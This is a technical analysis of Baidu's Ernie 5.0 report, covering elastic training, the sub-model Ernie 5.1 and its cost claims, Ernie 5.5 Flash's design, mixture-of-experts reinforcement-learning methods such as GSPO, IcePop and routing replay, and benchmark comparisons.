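Elastic training could also make the full model worse, because part of the run goes to smaller versions. With elastic depth, the full model came out 0.004 better than the ordinary one. The team suggests that skipping layers acts as regularization, which keeps the model from relying too much on particular details. With elastic width, the full model came out 0.007 worse. Both differences are smaller than the 0.012 gap between Baidu's own ordinary models, which scored 1.945 in two of the tests and 1.957 in the third, apparently with the same settings. If that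 gap is chance variation, neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Elastic sparsity made the full model worse by 0.024, twice the gap, so that effect is easier to believe. It raises the full model's perplexity by 2.4 percent, far more than the later step from a top-k of 8 to 4 does.

Baidu did not report how an ordinary model performs when cut in the same way, so the table cannot show how much elastic training helped. An ordinary model might also perform well with a top-k of 2, because the experts that the router ranks highest contribute most to the output in any such model. Baidu could have run this control without further training by running the ordinary models again with fewer layers or experts.

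There is also no comparison with small models trained from scratch, which would probably beat the sub-models. If loss falls with computing power at the rate that Shukor and colleagues measured, a model trained with a quarter less computing would reach a loss of about 1.97 here, compared with 2.137 for the 12-layer sub-model. Limited training at that depth may explain much of the difference. If the software drew every reduced depth equally often, it used exactly 12 layers for one example in 75, or about 3.3 billion of the 250 billion tokens. A sub-model fresh from elastic training is therefore better seen as a starting point for more training than as a finished model.

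### The large-scale test

Baidu also tried elastic training on an experimental version called Ernie 5.0-Exp. Baidu does not explain this version's size or exactly how it relates to the released model. The team made two reduced versions of Ernie 5.0-Exp. One is the same model, without further training, with its top-k cut to 25 percent when it generates answers. The other is a sub-model reduced in all three dimensions, with 35.8 percent of the total parameters and 53.7 percent of the activated ones.

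| Benchmark | What it tests | Ernie 5.0-Exp | Top-k cut to 25% | 35.8% sub-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 95.00 | 94.10 | about 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | programming | 73.35 | 70.70 | 70.93 |
| TAU2 | customer service with tools | 79.35 | 77.34 | 77.23 |
| MMMU | university-level questions with images | 74.11 | 73.78 | 75.11 |
| MathVista | mathematics with images | 83.70 | 84.90 | 84.50 |
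| VisualPuzzles | visual logic | 59.93 | 57.98 | 60.39 |
| SimpleVQA | facts about images | 63.40 | 62.19 | 62.86 |
| Average | | 75.55 | 74.43 | 75.17 |

(The sub-model's ZebraLogic score follows from its average.)

Cutting the top-k cost 1.12 points on average and made decoding, the step-by-step generation of output, more than 15 percent faster. That is a small gain for using a quarter of the experts. Baidu does not explain it, but a short calculation shows where to look. If s is the share of decoding time that depends on the top-k, cutting that part to a quarter speeds up decoding by a factor of

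1 / (1 − 0.75 · s)

A factor of 1.15 gives an s of about 0.17, so only around a sixth of the time depended on how many experts each token used.

One reason is that every token also passes through attention and other parts that the top-k does not affect. Baidu has published the dimensions of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, which give an idea of the proportions. Its experts work on vectors of 2,048 numbers and have an inner size of 2,048. If each expert has the usual three matrices, it holds about 12.6 million parameters, and the ten selected experts in each of 42 layers hold 5.3 billion. The model activates 14 billion parameters, so cutting its top-k by three quarters would reduce that number by only 28 percent.

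The other likely reason is memory traffic. During decoding, chips often spend more time fetching weights than calculating with them, and a server processes tokens from many users at once. If a batch of 512 tokens is routed evenly across a layer with 512 experts, practically every expert receives at least one token with a top-k of 8. With a top-k of 2, about 86 percent of them still do, so the chips have to fetch nearly as many weights.

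The sub-model appears to perform much better for its size than the full model, scoring only 0.38 points lower on average with about a third of the parameters. It beat the full model on four of the seven tests, but its losses of more than 2 points were in programming and tool use, the skills businesses care about most.

Unlike the version with a lower top-k, the sub-model went through its own mid-training (the stage with longer sequences) and post-training, with the same data and methods as the full model. The result is good evidence that a sub-model can become nearly as capable as its parent on these tests. It is weak evidence that elastic training helped, because an ordinary model pruned to the same size might have recovered just as well. Baidu promotes elastic training as a way to deploy models of different sizes "without retraining", but it retrained the smaller stored model extensively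 in its large-scale test.

The choice of tests also favors the sub-model. A network with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, but the list has no text-only test of factual knowledge. Baidu used five such tests on Ernie 5.0. Baidu also did not test whether the sub-model can still recognize speech, talk, or generate images and video.

### Ernie 5.1 and the 6 percent claim

Baidu announced Ernie 5.1 on 9 May 2026. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026) reports that the model has about a third of Ernie 5.0's total parameters and about half of its active ones. That works out to about 800 billion parameters, with fewer than 36 billion active. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on ten 80-gigabyte chips instead of thirty. Ernie 5.1's parameter proportions are so close to those of the experimental sub-model that Baidu probably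 used the same cut or a very similar one.

Baidu claims that pre-training Ernie 5.1 cost 6 percent as much as pre-training comparable models. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* attributes the saving to the heavy computing Baidu had already done for Ernie 5.0. i-SCOOP's *Ernie 5.1 from Baidu cuts compute costs while chasing top AI models* also notes that the figure does not cover everything that went into the model.

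How much did Baidu save if the parent counts too? Training cost is roughly proportional to activated parameters times tokens. Let the cost of pre-training a model like Ernie 5.1 from scratch be 1. Ernie 5.0 activates twice as many parameters, so on the same number of tokens it costs 2. The totals are then

with elastic training: 2 + 0.06 = 2.06

with two separate runs: 2 + 1 = 3

By this estimate, Baidu saved 31 percent on the pair, which is substantial but far below 94 percent. The saving grows with each additional sub-model. Ten sub-models would bring the total to 2.6, compared with 12 for separate runs. So far, Ernie 5.1 is the only released model that Baidu is known to have taken from Ernie 5.0.

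The 6 percent figure may be a good estimate of the extra cost for a company that was going to train Ernie 5.0 anyway. If comparable models train on 30 trillion tokens, 6 percent would cover 1.8 trillion, a believable amount for the mid-training that a sub-model needs. A company that wanted only the smaller model would have spent about twice as much this way as it would have by training that model directly. Pruning and distillation also reuse a parent model's training, so a comparison with those methods would be more informative than one with models trained from scratch. Baidu has not published such a comparison, and the accounts of its announcement do not name the "comparable" models.

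Baidu has said that a cluster of domestic Kunlun chips supported the development of the 5.1 series. This is less impressive if, as the low figure suggests, most of the pre-training had already taken place during the run for Ernie 5.0.

### How Ernie 5.1 performs

On 9 May, Ernie 5.1 scored 1,223 on Search Arena, a public leaderboard for models that answer using web search. According to The Decoder, it ranked fourth worldwide and first among Chinese models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (1,255 and 1,236) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Search (1,242). On the Text Arena, a preview version ranked thirteenth with 1,476. Ernie 5.0 had scored 1,460 in January, as reported in The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.0 tops all Chinese AI models in LMArena*. The leader in May, Claude Opus 4.7 in its thinking mode, scored 1,503. On the usual scale for such ratings, its 27-point lead over the Ernie 5.1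 preview means it would win about 54 percent of direct comparisons between the two.

In Baidu's own tests, Ernie 5.1 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On AIME26, a mathematics competition, it scored 99.6 with tools, just below Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google at 99.9. These scores are so high that the test can no longer distinguish between good models.

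These results show that a model cut from Ernie 5.0 can be a competitive product, but the cut may still have done some harm. Baidu also changed the post-training, and better post-training can make up for a weaker base model. The experiment with Ernie 5.0-Exp is better evidence of the cut's effect, since both models there received the same treatment.

The new post-training has four stages. Baidu first fine-tuned the model on a broad set of instructions. It then trained separate specialist models for code, reasoning and agent tasks, each with its own rewards. In the third stage, a single student model generated its own answers and learned from the specialists' probabilities for each token. The last stage was reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation and creative writing. Baidu wanted to avoid another "seesaw" in which training a model to code makes it worse at writing, this time between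 skills instead of media.

The third stage uses a measure called reverse KL divergence. At each token it compares the student's probabilities p with the teacher's probabilities q, over all tokens v in the vocabulary:

D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

The penalty is high when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher rates as unlikely. It is mild when the student leaves out some of the teacher's good options. If the teacher gives two openings for a story equal probability and the student always writes the first, D is only ln 2, or 0.69, whereas it would be infinite with p and q reversed. A student trained to minimize D can therefore become accurate but repetitive. Baidu gives much the same reason for the final stage, saying that distilled answers tend to be too polished and to lack variety.

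### Ernie 5.5 Flash starts over

Baidu pre-trained its next language model, Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens rather than building it from Ernie 5.0, and released it on 5 November 2026. The first post-trained version, Flash Preview, followed about a week later, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu published Flash Preview's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and the post-training focused on coding, agents and knowledge work, TechNode reported at the time.

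Size is one likely reason Baidu did a new training run instead of cutting another model out of Ernie 5.0. Flash has 280 billion parameters, less than 12 percent as many as Ernie 5.0, while the sub-model in Baidu's large-scale test kept 35.8 percent. The small-scale results suggest that keeping only about a third as many parameters as that sub-model probably would not leave a good model.

A sub-model also inherits its parent's design, and Baidu wanted a different one. In Flash, only one layer in seven keeps access to every earlier token. The others compress each block of 128 tokens into a single stored entry and keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. For a text of one million tokens, seven layers of Flash store about 1.05 million entries, not counting the short windows, compared with seven million for seven ordinary layers. Elastic training can remove layers from Ernie 5.0, but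 it cannot convert the remaining ones to this design.

Flash also uses several routers that score the experts jointly, because Baidu found that a single router's scores correlate only weakly with how useful each expert is, especially in the middle and deeper layers. Experts that the router leaves out for a token receive no training signal from it, so training does not correct the router when it leaves out a better expert. This matters for elastic training too, because a lower top-k keeps the experts with the highest scores, which may not be the most useful.

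Ernie 5.0 has a separate module for predicting tokens further ahead. Flash instead reuses the last layer of its backbone, as 凤凰网科技's *百度发布最新模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026) explains. Flash also has an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer, where Ernie 5.0 has experts. Baidu may have made this change because it trained Flash with a version of the Muon optimizer, which can make experts in that layer harder to balance.

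By the rule of six operations per activated parameter and token, the new training run for Flash took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Pre-training a model with 36 billion activated parameters on as many tokens would take 7.2 × 10²⁴. The extra compute for Ernie 5.1, at 6 percent of that, would be 4.3 × 10²³. Flash has about a third of the parameters of Ernie 5.1, yet on these assumptions Baidu used more than six times as much compute on it as on turning part of Ernie 5.0 into Ernie 5.1, so it evidently considered the new design worth the extra compute.

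Baidu compared Flash Base with other base models of about the same size, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (284 billion parameters) and MiMo-V2.5-Base (310 billion). Baidu reports leading results in several areas, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). Baidu's tests of elastic training lack this kind of comparison.

### Which later models kept what

Baidu used elastic training to produce Ernie 5.1, but there is no sign that it used the method again for Flash. Baidu does not mention it when describing Flash's design goals and architecture, and neither 智东西 nor 凤凰网科技 lists it among the model's new techniques. Flash therefore probably does not contain smaller models that could be extracted.

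The main line seems to have lost the ability to produce images and sound sooner. The Decoder describes Ernie 5.1 as a language model, and Codersera's *Baidu ERNIE 5.1*, a weaker source, states that the model handles only text. Baidu lists Flash Base under text generation on Hugging Face.

| Model | Released | Origin | Elastic training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 | January 2026 | from scratch | yes | text, images, audio, video |
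| ERNIE-Image | April 2026 | separate diffusion model | none known | images |
| Ernie 5.1 | May 2026 | sub-model of Ernie 5.0 | through its parent | text |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash | November 2026 | from scratch | none known | text |

If Ernie 5.1 handles only text, that could help explain why it lost so little performance when Baidu removed two thirds of the parameters. Many of Ernie 5.0's experts work mainly on images, video or sound, and a text model can do without them. Baidu has not revealed how it chose which experts to keep, so this explanation is a guess. The experimental sub-model still interpreted images well, so a smaller model can still handle images.

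Baidu now uses at least one separate system for video. At Baidu World in November 2026, it presented a studio for short animated dramas that runs on its own video generation model and costs 0.2 yuan per second of video, according to 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026). The language model it announced there was Flash Preview. No model Baidu has released since Ernie 5.0 is known to produce all four media from one backbone.

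## Reinforcement learning on a very sparse model

After supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of long step-by-step reasoning, Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. This phase combined reasoning, tool use and instruction following across several media.

Ernie 5.0's size and sparsity both complicate reinforcement learning. Training requires an enormous number of answers, and generating them with a 2.4-trillion-parameter model is slow. The router, which picks a few experts out of many, can also pick different ones when the training software processes the same answer again.

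### Comparing answers to the same problem

In GRPO, a widely used method, the model answers each problem several times. The advantage of answer i measures how its reward rᵢ compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

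Developers usually split a large batch of answers into several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

wₜ = p(token t, updated model) / p(token t, model that wrote the answer)

GRPO uses clipping, which stops training from pushing a token's ratio further once it has moved far enough in the intended direction, for example from 1 to above 1.27.

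The reward belongs to the whole answer, so Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the correction should too. Their method, GSPO, replaces the single-token ratios with their geometric mean over an answer of n tokens:

s = (w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ)^(1/n)

GSPO averages the token ratios over a whole answer, which helps mixture-of-experts models in particular. In a 48-layer model from Alibaba, one update changed about 10 percent of the experts that processed the same answer, which made the ratios of single tokens fluctuate. The mean over a long answer is much steadier. GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model learned faster. Baidu used GSPO as the basis for Ernie 5.0's reinforcement learning.

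### Waiting for the slowest answer

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* says that generating answers takes more than 90 percent of reinforcement learning time. This may not be a measurement of Ernie 5.0, because *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure in almost the same words and credits it to earlier work. The share can be much lower. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that when the Ling Team, at China's Ant Group, made answer generation 2.5 times as fast, each complete training step became only 1.5 times as fast, which implies that generation had taken about 56 percent of the time.

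In the simplest setup, long answers delay training because it can't start until every answer in the batch is finished, and most of the GPUs sit idle in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues' method, APRIL, starts more answers than it needs and stops as soon as enough are complete. It saves the unfinished ones and continues them in the next round.

Baidu objects that APRIL would train on easy problems first and on a cluster of hard ones later, because quick answers usually belong to easy problems. These swings in difficulty could harm learning. Baidu's unbiased replay buffer keeps the problems in their original order. It waits for the slowest answer in the current batch and uses the free capacity to start on later batches.

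Suppose a server can generate four answers at a time and each training batch holds four. For simplicity, each problem gets one answer and updates take no time. Problems A to D need 1, 1, 2 and 8 minutes, E to H need 1, 2, 2 and 3, and I to L need 1, 4, 4 and 4. The table shows which answers each update uses and when it happens.

| Method | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each batch | A, B, C, D (minute 8) | E, F, G, H (minute 11) | I, J, K, L (minute 15) |
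| APRIL | A, B, C, E (minute 2) | F, G, H, I (minute 5) | D, J, K, L (minute 9) |
| Baidu's buffer | A, B, C, D (minute 8) | E, F, G, H (minute 8) | I, J, K, L (minute 9) |

APRIL and Baidu's buffer both finish in 9 minutes instead of 15. With APRIL, the average answer takes 1.25 minutes in the first batch, 2 in the second and 5 in the third. This is the drift that worries Baidu. With Baidu's buffer, the averages are 3, 2 and 3.25 minutes.

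The drawback of Baidu's method is that the model trains on older answers. In the example, the original model wrote everything except the last minute of L, so the second and third updates use answers from a model that has since changed. With a buffer of N batches, an answer can be up to N − 1 updates out of date. Baidu does not disclose N or discuss this drawback.

Zhou and colleagues' own results give little support to Baidu's objection. They tested APRIL on mathematics problems with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. APRIL increased the number of tokens generated per second by 22.5 percent on average, and final accuracy was 2.1 points higher than with ordinary training. Two of the twelve comparisons account for most of the accuracy gain, and the other ten average only 0.4 points, but the results show no sign of harm. Ernie 5.0 may be more vulnerable because Baidu mixed many kinds of task,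 so stopping early could favor whole categories with short answers as well as easy problems.

Later work on other models shows that the bias occurs but can be managed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short answers dominate the first batches when generation and training run independently. DeepSeek's remedies include discarding some of the early short answers and limiting how many answers from each dataset the model generates at once. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several batches' worth of answers before the first update, so that the long ones have time to finish. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), on a model for machine-learning engineering, reports that independent generation cut the average step from 97 to 51 minutes, and that the number of training steps per task stayed within two of the median. None of these teams needed Baidu's strict ordering. Baidu published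 no comparison of its buffer with APRIL or with simple waiting, so the buffer's effect on speed and on the finished model is unknown.

The buffer is part of a larger system in which a central controller coordinates training, answer generation, scoring and the simulated environments where the model practices using tools. These parts run on separate resources, and Baidu can scale each one independently. Idle CPUs in the cluster run the environments and check answers, which leaves the GPUs free for the model. Baidu doesn't say how many machines it used. For comparison, *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a much smaller model whose developers used 44 machines to generate answers and 16 to train on them.

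### Two programs, two probabilities

Developers typically generate a model's answers with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Expert routing can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one by sending a token to a different expert. In the earlier load-balancing example, expert C beat expert B by 0.5901 to 0.5899, so a rounding difference of slightly more than 0.0002 would reverse their order. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 2,048 mathematics problems and then ran the answers through the training program. About 10 percent of the routers chose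 different experts the second time, and 94 percent of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

Such differences can ruin a training run. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for a tenth of tokens, and training collapsed.

The Ling Team developed a remedy called IcePop while training a trillion-parameter model, Ring-1T. For each token, it computes the ratio

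k = p(training program) / p(generation program)

with the same weights in both programs. The mask M then decides how much the token counts:

M(k) = k if α ≤ k ≤ β, and 0 otherwise

The Ling Team set α to 0.5 and β to 5. In tests on a smaller model, these settings excluded one or two tokens in a thousand. Without this exclusion, rewards collapsed after 180 to 200 steps.

The limits seem to need tuning for each model. The Ling Team's training became unstable almost immediately when they lowered β to 2, but *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reports stable gains with the same value. Baidu does not publish its limits.

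### Masking a token or a whole answer

The ERNIE Team first tried to combine IcePop with GSPO by applying the mask to whole answers. It took the geometric mean of k over the tokens in an answer and discarded the answer if the mean fell outside the limits. The final version keeps GSPO's ratio s for the whole answer but masks tokens individually.

The difference shows up in an answer of four tokens, using the Ling Team's limits.

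| Token | Generation program | Training program | k | Mask on the whole answer | Mask on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | discarded | kept |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.96 | discarded | kept |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | discarded | discarded |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.025 | discarded | kept |

The geometric mean is (1.00 · 0.96 · 0.05 · 1.025)^(1/4) = 0.47, which is below 0.5, so the whole-answer mask discards three good tokens along with the bad one. The mask can also let a bad token through. If the training program had given the third token a probability of 0.04, its k would be 0.10 and the mean would be 0.56, so the whole answer would pass.

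In Baidu's mixed version, a token contributes

M(kⱼ) · min(s · A, clip(s) · A)

where clip(s) keeps s within its allowed range. The printed formula does not include a sum over the tokens of an answer, although masking them separately requires one. Baidu presumably averages over the tokens, as Zheng and colleagues do in a variant of GSPO that allows a different advantage for each token.

Baidu's evidence for the mixed version is a pair of training curves. They track entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it is nearly certain. Two options at 50 percent each have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Training stayed stable with the mixed version, but with the whole-answer mask Ernie 5.0 went through what the ERNIE Team calls entropy collapse, a sharp rise or fall in entropy early in training. Because this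 is direct evidence from the full-size model, the mixed version is the best supported of Baidu's reinforcement learning methods. But the team shows curves for only these two versions, so it is unclear whether the mixed version also beats the original IcePop with GRPO.

The team's explanation for the collapse is less convincing. It says the whole-answer mask removed many low-entropy answers, meaning those the model was confident about. Confident answers should be the last ones to go, according to a formula from Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*:

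k = p + (1 − p) · d

Here p is the training program's probability for the token, and d is the odds of the token in the training program divided by its odds in the generation program. If d is 2, k is 1.8 for a token with a probability of 0.2 but only 1.01 for one with 0.99. Yu and colleagues also found, on a mixture-of-experts model, that the typical size of the disagreement hardly depends on how confident the model is. So k should tend to be further from 1 for tokens the model is less confident about, which fits the Ling Team's finding that the tokens IcePop excluded had unusually high entropy. Ernie 5.0 may behave differently, and Baidu published no data on this.

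The whole-answer mask must also have been very strict. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a k of 0.05 lowers the mean only to 0.997 if the others match perfectly. To discard many long answers, Baidu would have needed limits much closer to 1 than the Ling Team's, so the two versions may have differed in strictness as well as in what they mask.

Yu and colleagues tested related methods on three smaller models, training each on grade-school mathematics and averaging its accuracy over five mathematics tests.

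| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Mask on whole answers | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| CIS (Yu and colleagues) | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Masking individual tokens worked better than masking whole answers on all three models, which supports Baidu's choice, although only the gap on the first model is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The whole-answer mask in this test used the product of the ratios instead of their mean, and the researchers did not test Baidu's mixture. Their own method, CIS, performed best on all three models. It limits how much tokens can count instead of dropping them, with a tighter limit for tokens the model is confident about.

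The INTELLECT-3 report combines the two kinds of mask. It masks single tokens and drops a whole answer only if one of its tokens has a ratio below 0.00001. It describes the token mask as critical, because runs could otherwise crash after several days.

### Making the two programs agree

A mask only limits the effects of the mismatch between training and generation, so Baidu also reduced the mismatch by using the same FP8 operators (low-precision arithmetic routines) for both. This removes one source of rounding differences.

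Baidu also adopted Ma and colleagues' method, rollout routing replay. The generation program records which experts it chose for each token. The training program uses the same experts but still computes their weights from its own scores, so the router can keep learning. If generation chose experts A and C in the earlier example, training uses A and C even if its own router would have selected B.

The evidence for replay is strong, though it comes from other models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay halved the average mismatch, to nearly the level of a model without experts, and made large disagreements about ten times rarer. It slowed training by only about 3 percent. Ma and colleagues then compared several ways of training a fine-tuned version of the model, using one update per batch. The TIS method in the table caps the ratio k at 2 instead of masking tokens.

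| Method | Best average on four mathematics tests | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.23 | step 60 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.24 | step 105 |
| GRPO with replay | 71.83 | none |
| GRPO with TIS and replay | 70.14 | none |

Correcting the ratio brought no further benefit once replay had removed most of the mismatch. The ERNIE Team does not say whether replay was already running when it recorded the training curves for its mask. If it was not, the mask may likewise matter less in the finished system than those curves suggest.

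Zheng and colleagues had argued that GSPO makes routing replay unnecessary, but the version they had used before replayed the old model's choices in the training program. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from replaying the generation program's choices, as Baidu does. Only the second method removes routing differences between the two programs. When Ma and colleagues added it to GSPO, with eight updates per batch, the average score rose from 66.76 to 69.00, so Baidu had good reason to use both. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on another mixture-of-experts model, calls replay the single most important change for stable reinforcement learning in such models.

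Replay fits less well with Baidu's buffer. The router changes with every update, so the recorded choices become outdated, which *PR2* (2026) calls a key reason replay can degrade training. The buffer makes this worse by holding answers back for later updates. If Ernie 5.0's router changes as fast as the one Zheng and colleagues measured, many of the recorded choices could differ from its current ones after only a few updates. Baidu doesn't describe how it handles this.

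### Spending less effort on easy problems

The ERNIE Team gives another cause of entropy collapse: the model keeps practicing problems it can already solve and becomes too certain too early. Its remedy, the well-learned positive sample mask, reduces the weight of an answer when the model solves the problem reliably and wrote the answer with little uncertainty:

weight = 1 − a if accuracy > τ and entropy < η, and 1 otherwise

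Accuracy is the share of correct answers in the group, while entropy is calculated for each answer. The thresholds τ and η define what counts as well learned, and the parameter a, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the answer loses.

Suppose the model gets seven of eight answers right, τ is 0.8 and a is 1. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65. If the model was confident in all the right answers, the mask removes them, and training only pushes the model away from the wrong answer. If all eight were right, the mask would change nothing, because every advantage would be zero. The mask therefore affects only problems the model solves often but not always.

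As printed, the formula does not depend on whether an answer is correct. The mask would therefore also remove wrong answers that the model was equally confident in, even though training should correct them. The word "positive" in the name suggests that Baidu applies the mask only to right answers.

The ERNIE Team does not compare results with and without this mask or give its thresholds. A simpler approach, used for INTELLECT-3, is to stop sampling a problem once the model solves it every time. This saves the compute needed to generate answers, but it keeps the mostly solved problems that Baidu's mask is meant to address.

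### Hints for problems the model cannot solve

A problem that the model never solves also produces only zero advantages, however many answers it writes. For such problems, Baidu gives the model the beginning of a worked solution as a hint. In the team's example, the problem asks for the number of ways to join the 24 corners of a regular polygon in pairs with segments of equal length. The hint restates the task and notes that the corners are equally spaced on a circle. The model continues from there, and if it succeeds even occasionally, training can reinforce the successful answers.

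The share of the reasoning that the model gets to see follows a schedule:

p = p₀ · exp(−γ · t · pass)

Here p₀ is the initial share, t is the number of training iterations so far and γ sets how fast the hint shrinks. The last factor, pass, is the problem's pass@k score, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measured before reinforcement learning. The table uses illustrative values of p₀ = 50 percent and γ = 0.01 because Baidu does not give the real ones.

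| Initial pass rate | Start | After 100 iterations | After 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the printed formula, the hint never shrinks for a problem with an initial pass rate of zero, because the exponent is always zero. The ERNIE Team writes that hints gradually fade until the model explores entirely on its own, but this does not happen for these problems, which need hints most. The model could become good at finishing their solutions without ever practicing how to begin them, which it has to do when users ask it questions.

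Baidu's software may differ from the formula. Updating the pass rate during training would fix the problem, because the hint would start to shrink once the model succeeded. Adding a small constant to the pass rate would also fix it. The team has not published a comparison of training with and without hints, or the share of problems that started with a pass rate of zero, which would show how much the flaw matters.

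## What the text benchmarks and public rankings show

Baidu claims that one network can learn text, images, audio and video together without getting worse at any of them. Text is a demanding test of that claim because many of Ernie 5.0's rivals were trained mostly or entirely on language. The evidence comes from Baidu's own benchmark tables, users' votes on a public leaderboard, and a few outside tests, mainly of the November preview.

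### The base model against DeepSeek and Kimi

The ERNIE Team compared its base model with two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp-Base and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2-Base, on 22 text benchmarks. Ernie came first on 19. On most tests, the team showed the models between one and ten solved examples before each question. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek | Kimi K2 | Ernie 5.0 |
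|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | facts from Wikipedia | 52.60 | 61.66 | 74.48 |
| PopQA | facts about people, places and works | 48.73 | 51.74 | 65.24 |
| ChineseSimpleQA | short factual questions in Chinese | 74.19 | 78.29 | 90.09 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 88.60 | 88.40 | 90.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 68.27 | 67.19 | 75.58 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 90.70 | 92.49 | 91.98 |
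| CMMLU | Chinese exam questions | 88.43 | 90.61 | 89.69 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 65.70 | 65.90 | 73.89 |
| HumanEval+ | short programming tasks | 53.99 | 70.73 | 80.86 |
| MBPP+ | short programming tasks | 78.77 | 79.36 | 79.10 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in other languages | 70.99 | 61.50 | 78.94 |
| INCLUDE | exams from many countries | 77.45 | 72.29 | 77.81 |

On the four tests of factual recall, Ernie scored 10 to 13.5 points higher than the better of its two rivals. It led by 2 points on MMLU and was slightly behind Kimi K2 on C-Eval, CMMLU and MBPP+. Part of this difference arises because a model that already scores 88 can't gain 13 points. But Ernie's advantage is still largest in recall when measured by errors. It made 54 percent fewer errors than Kimi K2 on ChineseSimpleQA and 17 percent fewer than DeepSeek on MMLU.

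The coding results are harder to trust. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ both consist of short Python tasks, yet Ernie led by 10 points on one and trailed on the other. DeepSeek's scores on the two differ by 25 points. The team gave the models no solved examples on either test, and a base model can lose many points by answering in the wrong format.

Ernie 5.0 is the largest of the three models. *ChatGPT-5 versus other mainstream large language models*, a medical comparison of chatbots, gives DeepSeek-V3.1 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. V3.2-Exp is the same size. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 at 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, the same as the original K2. Ernie therefore has 3.6 times as many parameters as DeepSeek's model and 2.4 times as many as Kimi K2, and it may activate about twice as many as either.

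Size alone could account for much of the lead in recall, because a larger network has more room to store facts. The three models rank in order of their total parameters on all four recall tests, with Ernie first and DeepSeek last. Kimi K2 beats DeepSeek on these tests although it activates fewer parameters, which suggests that recall depends on total rather than active parameters. On MMLU-Pro and MMLU, where reasoning counts for more, DeepSeek scores slightly higher than Kimi. Three models are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if size explained most of the lead.

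Baidu's data could also explain the results. The company runs a search engine and a large Chinese online encyclopedia, so it has unusually good access to the kind of text that answers ChineseSimpleQA questions. The ERNIE Team credits the design instead, writing that the multilingual results validate its tokenizer and shared expert routing, although Ernie 5.0's lead on INCLUDE is only 0.36 points. Comparing these three models cannot separate the explanations, because the models differ in size, data and architecture.

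The scores rule out severe damage to the model's language ability from learning pictures and sound. A badly damaged model would not lead on 19 of 22 text tests, even with a size advantage. The extra parameters could still easily be making up for a smaller loss.

### The finished model against its closed rivals

After post-training, the ERNIE Team tested the model on 21 benchmarks against four others, including closed models from OpenAI and Google.

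| Benchmark | What it tests | Ernie 5.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 74.01 | 28.02 | 54.00 | 51.30 | 69.33 |
| MultiChallenge | instructions over a long conversation | 65.98 | 42.43 | 51.50 | 58.30 | 62.50 |
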